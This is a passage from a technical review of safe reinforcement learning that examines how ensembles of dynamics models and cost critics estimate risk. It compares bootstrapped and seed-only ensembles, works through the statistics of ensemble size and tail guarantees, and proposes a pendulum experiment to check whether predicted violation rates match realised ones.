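A plan that is safe under a close draw may still be unsafe in reality, because the remaining error builds up over the episode. Prajapat and colleagues therefore simulate the plan under every draw and surround each predicted state with a ball that covers the tolerance r and the largest possible noise. The balls grow with each step, at a rate that depends on how strongly the dynamics amplify small differences. If all the balls stay inside the safe region, the real trajectory does too, with probability at least 1 − η. During operation, the controller discards draws whose predictions deviate too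 far from what happens, using a threshold that never removes the close draw.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies this theorem to learning over many episodes. It draws functions from the prior and clips them to a confidence band that narrows as data arrive. Clipping cannot move the close draw further from the truth while the band contains the true dynamics. The policy must then keep its expected cost under every draw below the budget by a margin of

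r · √n · T² · c / σ,

where n is the number of state variables, T the number of steps, c the largest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. With n = 4, T = 100, c = 1 and σ = 0.1, the margin is 200,000r. Keeping it to 10, when the highest possible cost is 100, requires r = 0.00005, and so small a tolerance makes p tiny.

### The numbers used in experiments

The experiments in the two papers used between 5 and 20 million models, and only one of the numbers below came directly from the sample-size formula.

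| Experiment | Models | How the number was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, Prajapat and colleagues | 70 | Formula, with an estimated small-ball probability |
| Car, Prajapat and colleagues | 200; 20,000; 20 million | Number first, then the tolerance it allows |
| Pendulum and cart-pole, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | 30 | To match the computing cost of an earlier method |
| Neural ensembles, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | 5 | Sufficient in tests |

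The pendulum example that needed 70 models was a favourable case. Its only unknown was one function of two inputs, and 36 almost noise-free measurements covered the whole operating range. Needing 70 draws at η = 0.001 implies that each draw had about a 9% chance of being close enough. Prajapat and colleagues estimated this small-ball probability by counting how many draws fell near the posterior mean, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate. One iteration of the planner took about 105 milliseconds on a graphics processor, seven times the length of a control step.

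The car had three unknown functions. More draws allowed a smaller tolerance and a tighter prediction of where the car could go, although the improvement levelled off. With enough draws, the prediction showed that a 51-step lane change would stay on the track. An earlier method assumed the worst error independently at each step, and its predictions became too wide to be useful within 14 steps.

The gap between theory and practice is wider in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Its main Gaussian process experiments redraw the dynamics at every step (the TS1 scheme from the previous section), which the theorem does not cover. In a separate comparison with 30 draws, the paper also tested functions that stay fixed throughout learning, as the theorem requires, and found no violations on either task. The neural version uses five networks, and the paper calls it a heuristic that the theorems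 do not cover, because nothing ensures that one of the networks is close to the true dynamics.

### Two different promises

The scenario approach guarantees that a plan is safe in all but a small fraction of plausible models, while the small-ball approach guarantees safety in the true system if the assumptions about that system hold. Late braking meets the scenario guarantee at δ = 0.05 even if the real road is slippery. With the small-ball approach, if the road is slippery, the draws would include a model close to it with probability 1 − η, and the planner would then reject late braking.

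The stronger guarantee does not apply if the true dynamics are rougher than B allows, and a neural ensemble has no obvious counterpart to B that the designer could check. Of the two sampling papers, the one by Prajapat and colleagues keeps the state within its limits at every step, while *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits only the expected cost.

According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the required number is so large because the guarantee must cover the worst case in a very general class of problems, and far fewer models are enough in practice. On a real remote-controlled race car, five networks pretrained on 25,000 real transitions kept the average cost within budget over 75 episodes in each of three runs. A version that enforced the constraint only on the networks' average prediction had higher costs. These results support using several models instead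 of their average, but costs averaged over three runs are weak evidence about failures that occur once in a hundred episodes.

The bounds contain a lot of slack, because the figure of 1,320 allows for a plan that depends on 30 different models, and many plans probably depend on only a few. But a fixed plan needs all 59 models, because with 58, a plan that is unsafe in just over 5% of models can still pass more than 5% of the time. A sharper analysis of the planner's search could bring the requirement down towards 59, but not to five or ten, unless the designer assumes something about how risk varies across models.

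The small-ball approach can need fewer than 59 draws because its sample size depends on p instead of δ. This happens when the data have already removed most of the uncertainty about the dynamics. At η = 0.05, the pendulum would have needed 31 draws.

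## Does diversity come from resampled data or from random seeds?

The guarantees in the previous section require models drawn independently from a distribution that represents the uncertainty about the dynamics. The members of a neural ensemble all learn from one dataset, so they can differ only in how much weight each gives to each recorded transition and in the random choices of the training procedure.

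### Two recipes

In a bootstrapped ensemble, such as the one in PETS, each member trains on its own resample of the recorded transitions, drawn with replacement. The spread of their predictions shows roughly how much the model would change if the agent had collected a new dataset under the same conditions. Each network also normally starts from its own random weights, so the ensemble varies both the data and the training run.

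In a seed-only ensemble, every member trains on the full dataset. The members differ only in their random seeds, which set their initial weights and the order in which they process the data. The spread among members shows how much retraining on the same data with a new seed would change the model.

In linear regression, the training loss has a single best solution, which every seed reaches. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that an ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds therefore has no spread, however uncertain the fit. If each member instead trains with a suitable random prior and with random noise added to its target values, which is a form of bootstrapping, the ensemble reproduces the exact posterior as the number of members M grows.

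Neural networks can fit the same data well in many ways, so training with different seeds leads to different functions. But when only the seeds vary, the size of these differences need not reflect how much the data leave unknown.

### The points a resample leaves out

A bootstrap resample of n recorded transitions omits any given transition with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 37% for large n. Each ensemble member therefore learns from only about 63% of the distinct transitions, which makes its predictions less accurate. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) compared five-member ensembles on eight regression tasks and found that ordinary bootstrapping often raised the prediction error by around 20%.

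Resampling the data also gave worse confidence intervals than random seeds alone on all eight tasks. On one task, a simulated robot arm, the 80% intervals from resampling almost never contained the true value.

A designer can avoid leaving out points by reweighting the data instead of resampling them. One way is to draw a random number from an exponential distribution for each transition and divide each number by the average of all n. The resulting weights follow a Dirichlet distribution, scaled so that they average 1. They vary about as much as the counts in an ordinary resample, but none is zero. About 10% of transitions still have little influence, because their weights are below 0.1.

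Leaving out data matters most for rare events. Suppose 1,000 recorded transitions include a single skid. In a seed-only ensemble, every member trains on it. With ordinary bootstrapping, about 90% of five-member ensembles include at least one member trained without the skid. Some disagreement between members is appropriate because the evidence for skids is a single observation, but a member trained without it may treat skids as impossible. With Dirichlet weights, every member trains on the skid, but their estimates of how common skids are differ.

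However, missing data points may not be the main reason bootstrapping performs poorly. *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran, 2020) tested this explanation and found that bootstrapping had no benefit over simpler baselines, even after adjusting for the share of distinct points. Dirichlet weights could therefore restore the lost accuracy without making the bootstrap better than random seeds alone.

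Dwaracherla and colleagues object that this result comes from small ensembles, problems with little noise, and tests that score one prediction at a time. Such tests cannot detect errors like TS1's, where each step looks right but the whole trajectory is wrong.

In their own analysis, bootstrapping adds little when the signal-to-noise ratio is the same for all inputs, but can help considerably when it varies. The ratio probably varies in many control problems. For example, a car responds more predictably on dry asphalt than on ice.

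### Measuring the two parts in classifiers

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much of a bootstrapped ensemble's disagreement comes from resampled data and how much comes from random seeds. They studied classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible label. They measured disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. With two labels, it is 1 bit at 50:50 and 0 when the prediction is certain.

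To separate the sources, they trained several seeds on each bootstrapped dataset. If H is entropy, the mutual information is the sum of two parts:

resampling part = H(average over everything) − average over datasets of H(average over seeds),

seed part = average over datasets of [H(average over seeds) − average over seeds of H].

Suppose two models trained on one dataset with different seeds assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to a label, and two trained on another dataset assign 0.7 and 0.3. The dataset averages, 0.7 and 0.5, are close, so the resampling part is only 0.03 bits. Predictions within each dataset differ more, so the seed part is larger, at 0.13 bits.

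For each of four tasks, Jain and Bates trained one seed-only ensemble on the full data and one on each of ten datasets reweighted with Dirichlet weights. Each ensemble had ten networks, so each task took 110. They then fitted straight lines through the origin across all test points to compare the sizes of the parts.

| Task | Training examples | Ensemble size | Resampling part relative to seed part | Seed-only ensemble relative to seed part |
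|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 50,000 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1.28 million | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, 2 classes) | 900 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| AG News (articles, 4 topics) | 120,000 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Seeds account for about 65% to 83% of the disagreement. Ensembles that vary only the seed capture nearly all of this share and rank test points in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96.

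Seeds may account for an even larger share of the disagreement. An average over ten seeds still contains some seed noise, which makes the datasets appear to differ more than they do. When the disagreement is small, mutual information is roughly proportional to variance, and the leftover noise adds about 1/10 to the ratio with ten seeds and 1/4 with four. Without this noise, the figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet would be nearer 0.11 and 0.25.

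Jain and Bates conclude that seed-only ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is correct in theory. They prove that, with enough data, the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information, but the proof assumes that the training data identify a single best model. Under that assumption, all seeds would agree and the seed part of the estimate would be zero, as in linear regression. The theorem therefore supports only the resampling part, while most of the disagreement in the experiments comes from the seeds. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

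They also suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more effectively than collecting data. This can be true of the error in an average prediction, but training with another hundred seeds would provide no new evidence about whether a road is slippery.

For safe control, the larger gap is between classifying an image and predicting the tail of an episode's cost. Mutual information measures overall disagreement about one label, not the 95% quantile of cost after 100 steps. How much diversity comes from resampled data and how much from random seeds can also change over those steps.

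Suppose that the variance from limited data is 0.3 times the variance from seeds at each step, and that the data error is the same at every step, like the error from a wrong estimate of a car's mass, while the seed error changes independently from one state to the next. Over 100 steps, the accumulated seed variance grows by a factor of 100 and the accumulated data variance by a factor of 10,000, making the data variance 30 times the seed variance. Real seed errors are not fully independent between neighbouring states, but a one-step comparison still can't show which source dominates over an episode.

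### The same question in regression

Dynamics models predict continuous quantities, for which variance is the natural measure. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, divide a network's error into approximation error, which comes from the limits of the model class, data variability and procedural variability, which comes from the seed. For the average prediction of M members trained on the same data,

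variance = data part + (seed part)/M.

Training more ensemble members reduces only the part that comes from random seeds. To estimate both parts directly, a designer would have to bootstrap the whole ensemble. With 50 resamples and five seeds for each, that would require training 250 networks.

Huang and colleagues isolate the effect of a network's initial weights by training a second network from the same weights on artificial labels. They then subtract this effect from the original prediction. For extremely wide networks, this removes the seed's contribution exactly. With one resample of the data, four trained networks are enough for a confidence interval. With only four, however, a 95% interval extends 12.7 estimated standard deviations to each side, and it covers the average outcome, not the tail.

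Sluijterman and colleagues found a larger data part than Jain and Bates did. They fitted a simple model to each of several real datasets and treated it as the truth so that they could generate new data from it. On four such tasks, their estimates of the data part ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 times the seed part. On a larger task about protein structure, the data part exceeded the seed part whenever there were fewer than 5,000 training points, and a robot at the start of learning may have far fewer.

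Their own method trains a seed-only ensemble on the full data, then repeats the last 30% of each member's training with newly simulated target values. Starting late keeps the network close to its original solution, so the change in its predictions mostly reflects the data. The final predictor is the original ensemble, so accuracy does not drop. On seven of the eight tasks, the confidence intervals came closer to their intended coverage than those of the seed-only ensemble. The method requires about 30% more training.

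Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, compared both recipes with a reference that includes both sources of variation. On a synthetic problem with one input, they trained ten seeds on each of 20 fresh datasets. They also split a set of New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 trips and trained five seeds on each to predict the logarithm of trip duration. The table shows the average variance among predictions.

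| Task | Reference | Bootstrapped ensemble | Seed-only ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 100 points | 0.041 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Synthetic, 500 points | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Taxi trips, about 12,000 points | 0.0129 | 0.0082 | 0.0083 |

Bootstrapping did not recover the missing variance, even though each member trained on a sample only 60% as large as the dataset. Both ensembles' standard deviations were about 40% of the reference with 100 points, 50% with 500 points and 80% on the taxi data. At 40%, a safety margin of three estimated standard deviations equals only 1.2 reference standard deviations.

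The synthetic results vary too much between runs to rank the two recipes. Training length may explain part of the gap, since the reference networks always trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) and the ensembles trained for between 50 and 500.

On the taxi data, resampling contributed about a third as much diversity as random seeds did, in line with Jain and Bates. On the synthetic problem, seeds also contributed more diversity than resampling at almost every input, even though the datasets were small. Dataset size alone therefore does not determine the ratio between the two, and a designer cannot assume that a ratio measured on one task holds for another.

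### Correlated members

An error that comes from the shared data makes the members' errors correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two members, the average of M members is only as accurate as the average of

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This effective M can never exceed 1/ρ. Sluijterman and colleagues model each member's error as a shared part from the data plus an independent part from the seed, in which case ρ is the data part divided by the sum of both parts.

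The ratio from the taxi data gives a ρ of 0.26, so five members are worth 2.5 independent ones, ten are worth 3.0, and no number of seeds is worth more than 3.9. With a ratio of 0.94, the highest of the four estimates by Sluijterman and colleagues, five members are worth 1.7, ten are worth 1.9, and the limit is 2.1. The sample sizes derived earlier for independent members, such as 59 for a 5% limit, therefore do not apply to members that differ only in their seeds.

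The effective M describes the accuracy of the average, but the reliability of the worst-member rule depends on how the spread of the members compares with the error they share. Suppose the spread and the shared error are both normally distributed and the members have no systematic bias. If the data part equals the seed part, the true cost exceeds all five predictions with probability 17%, exactly as for independent draws from the correct posterior. The probability falls to 9% with the ratio from the taxi data and rises to 29% if the data part is four times the seed part.

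Seed variation can thus substitute for the missing data variation when the two happen to be similar in size. This may partly explain why seed-only ensembles often perform well, but it gives the designer no way to set a risk level.

### Errors that every member shares

An error that adds the same amount to every prediction leaves the spread unchanged, as can happen with Hou and colleagues' critic networks, which shared target values. Suppose a shared error lowers every prediction of a plan's cost by two standard deviations of the spread, and the seeds add independent normal errors with mean zero. The true cost then exceeds every prediction with probability 89% for five members and 79% for ten.

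Missing data can cause such an error under either recipe. If the 1,000 recorded transitions include no skid, no resample, Dirichlet weight or seed can add one. A skid rate of 0.3% per transition would still be compatible with the data at 95% confidence, and at that rate 26% of 100-step episodes would include at least one skid. A member may predict something unusual in unfamiliar states because of its random network weights, but that prediction is not based on evidence about skids.

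A common design can have the same effect. Members usually share their architecture, training loss and regularization, which favours simpler functions. In the synthetic problem of Jiménez and colleagues, the function changed rapidly in one region with almost no noise. All members smoothed over the changes in the same way, so their average was wrong while their disagreement stayed low. More data reduced the disagreement further, even where much of the error remained.

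The members do not ignore this error entirely. A network that predicts its own variance learns, on average,

predicted variance = true noise variance + (error in the predicted mean)²,

so it mistakes the systematic error for noise. A planner that simulates the model then draws this "noise" afresh at every step, so much of it cancels, while the real error keeps adding up in the same direction.

### Less disagreement in wider networks

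The spread also depends on the size of the networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten progressively wider networks on handwritten digits. As width increased, accuracy hardly changed, but the mutual information between members fell steadily, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like an average over many smaller ones hidden inside it. Averages differ less from each other than individual networks do. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on photographs into groups of increasing size and found that the larger the groups, the less their average predictions disagreed. Kirsch also extracted ten varied sub-networks from a single wide network and recovered much of the lost disagreement. This fits the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, does not prove it.

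The theory of very wide networks offers only partial support. Kirsch argues that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, whatever their initial weights. But the formula Huang and colleagues derive for this limit contains each network's random initial function, so the networks can still disagree away from the data.

An ensemble whose members disagree less is not necessarily worse at ranking inputs. In Kirsch's digit experiment, wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* reports that ensemble diversity does not meaningfully help to detect unfamiliar data. But a safety margin depends on the size of the spread, so a designer who widens the networks and keeps the same multiplier gets a narrower margin, even though the agent has learned nothing new about its environment.

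### Keeping only the best members

Some methods train more networks than they use and keep only the "elite", those with the lowest error on held-out validation data. For example, a designer might train seven networks and keep five. This can remove a network whose training failed and whose alarming predictions are not evidence about the real dynamics, but it can also remove a pessimistic but plausible model.

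If a member's validation error is unrelated to the cost it predicts for a plan, selecting members by validation error only makes the ensemble smaller. Assuming ideal independent draws, the true cost then exceeds every prediction with probability 1/6 instead of 1/8.

The effect is much larger if pessimistic members tend to have higher validation error. Suppose again that 5% of plausible models predict a slippery road. Seven independent members include at least one such model with probability 30%. If the validation data come mostly from dry roads, the slippery-road models are likely to rank last. If they do, and the designer drops the worst two members, a slippery-road model survives only if the seven included at least three, which has probability 0.4%. Five independent members without selection would include at least one with probability 23%.

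A Bayesian update on the validation data would also lower the weight of a slippery-road model, but only in proportion to how badly it predicted the data. Elite selection sets the model's weight to zero even when its error is only slightly higher than that of the next member.

The designer can check for this by keeping the discarded networks and simulating accepted plans under them too. If the discarded networks predict violations more often than the elite members do, and their training did not obviously fail, the selection has probably removed part of the tail.

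## What happened when researchers changed the ensemble size?

Larger ensembles take more computation and memory, as Berducci and Grosu point out, so a designer needs to know what the extra members achieve. Several groups have each trained a safe learning method with ensembles of different sizes. Most varied the number of critics, which predict total future cost or reward without simulating it. Results for critics do not necessarily apply to dynamics models, whose errors build up over many simulated steps.

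### Dynamics models in a safety filter

In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) varied the number of dynamics models under a safety constraint. Their method, X-MPSC, checks each action before the agent takes it. Each model in the ensemble predicts the next state and the size of the random error around it. X-MPSC extends these predictions over several steps to form a tube for each model, which is a sequence of ellipsoids surrounding the predicted states. It then looks for the action closest to the agent's choice that keeps all the tubes within the limits and ends them in a region the agent already handles safely. If it finds none, the agent follows the rest of the last plan that passed.

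This is the worst-member rule with an added margin of one standard deviation, and it does not use δ. If an ellipsoid just touches a limit after the first step, the chance of crossing that limit is 16% under that member's Gaussian. The margin becomes more conservative at later steps because the method adds the widths of successive ellipsoids, as if random errors never cancelled.

The standard version uses five ensemble members (M = 5). Gronauer and colleagues also tried smaller ensembles, training agents to swing up a simulated pendulum without exceeding limits on its angle and speed. They tested every combination of three ensemble sizes (one, three and five members), three planning horizons and three speeds of expanding the safe region, each with and without a rough physical model. They ran five trials of each of the 54 configurations, or 90 training runs per ensemble size.

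On the pendulum task, larger ensembles led on average to fewer violations during training. This average covers many settings, so it is unlikely to reflect a single lucky one. But the pendulum has only two state variables, and the team did not vary the ensemble size on its three harder tasks, where it always used five members. The physical model also cut violations about tenfold on average, even though its parameters were 20% off.

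Adding members also slowed each decision. On one processor core, the filter took 89 milliseconds with one member, 872 with five and 1,943 with ten. To limit the delay, the team used networks with at most 20 neurons per layer.

Gronauer and colleagues add that a larger ensemble makes the agent more conservative. When one model deviates from the rest, the agent has to satisfy that model's constraints even if they are wrong, which leaves fewer actions to choose from and can reduce reward.

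### Fewer violations without a better estimate

Under the worst-member rule, extra members tighten the constraint whether or not they improve the estimate of risk. A plan that passes with ten members also passes with any five of them, so adding members can only shrink the set of accepted plans. It also lowers the level of risk that the rule accepts. Without X-MPSC's extra margin, and under ideal conditions, the rule implies a tail level of 1/(M + 1) for M members, which is 50% with one member, 25% with three and 17% with five.

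Even ensemble members that rejected manoeuvres at random would reduce the number of violations. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 100 would end in a violation, and stays put whenever it rejects one. Each member rejects a random 20% of the manoeuvres.

| Members | Manoeuvres accepted | Violations | Violations per accepted manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 3 | 512 | 51 | 10% |
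| 5 | 328 | 33 | 10% |
| 10 | 107 | 11 | 10% |

Going from one member to five cuts violations by 59%, even though the ensemble cannot tell a dangerous manoeuvre from a safe one. X-MPSC's networks were surely better at telling them apart, since the agents still learned their tasks. But a drop in violations does not show how much of the improvement came from recognizing danger and how much from doing less.

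Ensemble size can have a similar effect when a method penalizes disagreement between models. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset and lose reward where their dynamics models are uncertain. The relationship between the number of models and the estimated uncertainty varied considerably with the penalty formula.

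Simple statistics would produce such a pattern, because the largest gap between any two predictions tends to grow as members are added. If predictions are normal with standard deviation σ, this gap averages 2.3σ for five members and 3.1σ for ten. A penalty based on it would grow by about a third without any new information, so a designer who compares ensemble sizes at a fixed penalty weight may be comparing different degrees of caution. The sample variance, with M − 1 in the denominator, stays the same on average. The paper measured performance by reward, so it provides no direct evidence about rare violations.

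### How critics are combined

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) kept the networks the same and compared three ways of combining an ensemble's cost estimates into the critics' learning targets. Taking the minimum underestimated costs and led to dangerous violations. Taking the maximum overestimated costs and made the solutions worse, while taking the average avoided both problems.

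The experiments also varied the ensemble size and the number of critics used to update the policy. Using more critics reduced violations, and taking the maximum of their estimates was safer than averaging them. The final method still averages all five critics because this kept cost estimates tight enough without hurting performance.

When the agent uses the highest of the critics' estimates, part of the benefit of adding critics is automatic, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to rise with their number. If the agent used the lowest instead, adding critics would lower the estimate and lead the agent to take more risks.

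*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the maximum of four cost critics and describes this as a heuristic. The maximum is meant to bias cost estimates upwards where the critics disagree, which makes underestimates less likely. That is a reasonable aim for a safety filter, but the maximum of four critics does not correspond to a chosen δ.

Averaging more critics does not make the estimate more cautious, so any benefit has to come from greater accuracy. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) averages its cost critics and compares ensembles of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16 on two simulated navigation tasks. Using more than one critic made the cost estimates much less variable during training, although the method was already stable and safe with one. Extra critics added little computing time because a graphics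 processor can evaluate them in parallel. Averaging should reduce variability in this way, but the result does not concern the tail.

### Cost critics with a CVaR constraint

In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) varied the number of cost critics in two algorithms that constrain CVaR, the existing WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic) and their own extension, ORAC. Each critic learns 32 quantiles of the future cost, and disagreement among the critics represents epistemic uncertainty.

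To explore more boldly, ORAC subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from each cost quantile when it chooses exploratory actions. This lowers the estimated cost of actions on which the critics disagree. The formula divides by the number of critics instead of that number minus one, so it underestimates the spread in small ensembles. For independent normal predictions, the average computed spread is about 60% larger with eight critics than with two. Changing the ensemble size therefore changes how boldly ORAC explores, even if the critics' underlying disagreement stays the same.

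In the test task, PointButton1, an agent must press the correct button while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. The CVaR budget was 10. The table shows the CVaR that the trained agents incurred, measured at the same δ used in training.

| Cost critics | WCSAC, δ = 0.5 | ORAC, δ = 0.5 | WCSAC, δ = 0.25 | ORAC, δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 9.9 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
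| 5 | 11.9 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 8.2 |

No column has a steady trend. Only four of the 16 results are within the budget, one for each ensemble size. WCSAC had its safest result and its lowest reward with three critics at δ = 0.25. McCarthy and colleagues conclude that five critics performed most consistently, although eight worked better for ORAC at δ = 0.25.

These figures are too noisy to support a preference for any ensemble size. Most come from four training runs each, but those for five critics are taken from the main experiment, which had ten runs. The standard deviation between runs is typically about 4. With four runs per size, two averages would have to differ by about 7 to be distinguishable at the usual 95% level. Eleven of the 12 differences between neighbouring sizes are smaller than that.

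McCarthy and colleagues used δ = 0.05 on another task, but did not vary the number of critics. In a small maze, the agent can take a long route that always costs 4, or a short one that usually costs 2 but costs 20 if a guard is present. With a guard present 15% of the time, the short route costs 4.7 on average, within the budget of 5, but its CVaR at δ = 0.05 is 20. ORAC, with only two critics, learned the long route in all ten runs, and WCSAC did so in six. When the guard was present 10% of the time, ORAC learned the long route in eight runs and WCSAC in three.

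Two critics can be enough here because the guard is part of the environment's randomness and appears often in the training data, so each critic can learn the tail on its own. But quantile learning could not reveal a slippery road that only one plausible model in 20 predicts, because that possibility is missing from the data.

### Critics that predict reward

Two other experiments with CVaR methods varied the number of critics that predict reward. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* tested ensembles of 1, 3, 5 and 10 pairs of reward critics, always with a single separate critic to estimate the cost distribution. On a task in which a two-legged robot must walk without exceeding a speed limit, performance improved from one pair to three and then hardly changed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how many cost estimates a safety constraint needs.

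The same paper also tested combining the reward critics by taking the lowest estimate across all pairs instead of the average. With this change, the agent failed to learn the walking task. As with cost estimates, taking an extreme value made the agent more pessimistic, and here it became too pessimistic to keep improving.

In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. Their critics also predict reward, which includes a penalty of 50 for a collision. The car's policy maximizes the average reward in the worst quarter of outcomes, and a separate filter corrects actions that would bring the car too close to an obstacle.

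The researchers varied the number of critics from three to ten. Increasing it from three to five raised the success rate and reduced violations, but using seven or ten gave no consistent further improvement. Parameters and computing time grew almost linearly with the number of critics, so the researchers chose five.

This plateau could occur even if five critics measure uncertainty inaccurately. The filter relaxes its limits when uncertainty is below the 95th percentile of the values seen and tightens them sharply above the 97.5th, so it depends partly on how a state ranks against others. Small ensembles can rank states well even when their estimates of the spread are rough. Once the ranking is good enough, adding critics may help little.

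### Mild tails

All three CVaR experiments that varied ensemble size used mild tail levels. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* constrained the average of the worst half of outcomes (δ = 0.5), Li and colleagues optimized the average of the worst quarter, and McCarthy and colleagues tested both levels. The average of the worst half includes many ordinary episodes, so it can look stable even if the estimate of the worst few per cent is poor.

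A theorem in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* shows how the possible error grows in a stricter tail. If e is the root-mean-square error over all the quantiles that a critic has learned, the error in its CVaR is at most

e / √δ.

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the quantile errors inside the tail, where all the error lies in the worst case. The bound is 1.4e at δ = 0.5, 4.5e at δ = 0.05 and 10e at δ = 0.01. The critic's error may be smaller than the bound, but the critic also has fewer examples of rare outcomes to learn from. Of ORAC's 32 quantiles, 16 describe the worst half of outcomes and fewer than two describe the worst 5%.

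### Averages that hide the change

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) measured how an ensemble's uncertainty estimates change with its size in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They trained ensembles of 2 to 50 classifiers on artificial tabular data and found the average uncertainty fairly stable. On image tasks, they trained ten members, averaged the results over every possible group of five, and again described the results as robust.

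Using five members instead of ten in deep ensembles changed the total uncertainty little in most cases, but lowered its epistemic part by about 11% to 17%. The aleatoric part hardly changed, which kept the total stable wherever that part was large. For networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 image set, for example, epistemic uncertainty was 0.0585 with five members and 0.0706 with ten, while aleatoric uncertainty was 0.0480 and 0.0482.

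Measured disagreement should be lower in a small ensemble. Wimmer and colleagues used mutual information, which behaves like a variance computed by dividing by M, the number of members, when the members differ only slightly. If the members are independent, such a variance averages 80% of its true value with five members and 90% with ten, so measured disagreement should average 11% lower with five than with ten.

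The gap grows when one member confidently disagrees with the rest. Half of all groups of five include that member. With two possible labels, those groups have a mutual information of 0.72 bits and the others have zero, so the average is 0.36 bits. That is 23% below the full ensemble's 0.47 bits. This second case more closely resembles a rare but dangerous possibility.

An average over many test images also hides the variation at any single image, but a safety margin has to be right at the state where the agent is about to act. If five independent members underestimate the spread at one state and overestimate it at another, the average may look accurate even though the margin at the first state is too narrow.

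### Predicted and realised violation rates

The experiments with X-MPSC, ORAC, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* and the simulated car report reward, cost and violations, which show whether the whole method worked. None of them compares the violation probability an ensemble predicted with how often violations occurred, so they do not show whether the risk estimate was correct.

McCarthy and colleagues come closest, because they report both the CVaR budget and the CVaR the agents incurred. The agents exceeded the budget in 12 of the 16 cases. But they don't report the critics' predictions, so the excess could come from underestimated costs or from training that had not yet satisfied the constraint.

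*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* cites a falling training loss as evidence that its cost quantiles are accurate. This is weak evidence because the target values come partly from a delayed copy of the same critic, so the loss can fall even when the critic's estimates of the costs of real episodes are wrong.

The safety argument for X-MPSC depends on the real trajectory staying inside at least one member's tube at each step, or at least between the tubes. Gronauer and colleagues could have tested this assumption directly by simply counting how often it held with one, three and five members. This count would measure coverage, whereas the number of violations also depends on how cautiously the agent behaves.

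More random seeds would not fill this gap on their own. In the pendulum experiment, different seeds changed the networks and the data they collected, but the pendulum always had the same mass and length. Repeated runs on one pendulum cannot show what fraction of plausible pendulums a plan would fail on.

A suitable experiment would start with 500 simulated pendulums whose mass, length and friction come from a known distribution. The researchers would collect a small dataset from each pendulum and train ten networks on each dataset. X-MPSC's pendulum networks have only ten neurons per layer, so training 5,000 of them should be practical. They would fix a list of plans before training, so that no plan could benefit from a particular ensemble's errors.

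The researchers would then predict each plan's average cost and violation probability, first with five of the networks and then with all ten, and run the plan 2,000 times on the true pendulum. If a plan violated the constraint 5% of the time, 2,000 runs would measure that rate to within about one percentage point.

If the plan is fixed and the draws are ideal and independent, the true average cost should exceed the highest prediction on 17% of pendulums for a five-member ensemble and 9% for a ten-member one. A higher rate would suggest that the members share errors or disagree too little. The precision of the measured rate depends mostly on the number of pendulums, because all runs on the same pendulum share the same modelling error. The standard error of the 17% figure is 1.7 percentage points with 500 pendulums, but would be 17 points with only five.

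The predicted probabilities need a separate check. Plans with a predicted risk of about 5% should actually violate the constraint about 5% of the time, averaged over pendulums. Repeating the check with plans chosen by a planner would show how much the search exploits the ensemble's errors.

A last comparison would test whether the five-member ensemble has fewer violations because it provides better information or only because it rejects more plans. The researchers would widen a single network's margin until it accepted the same share of plans as the ensemble, then compare violation rates among the accepted plans. If the ensemble still had a lower rate, its advantage could not come only from rejecting more plans.

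## Do larger or cheaper ensembles estimate tails better?

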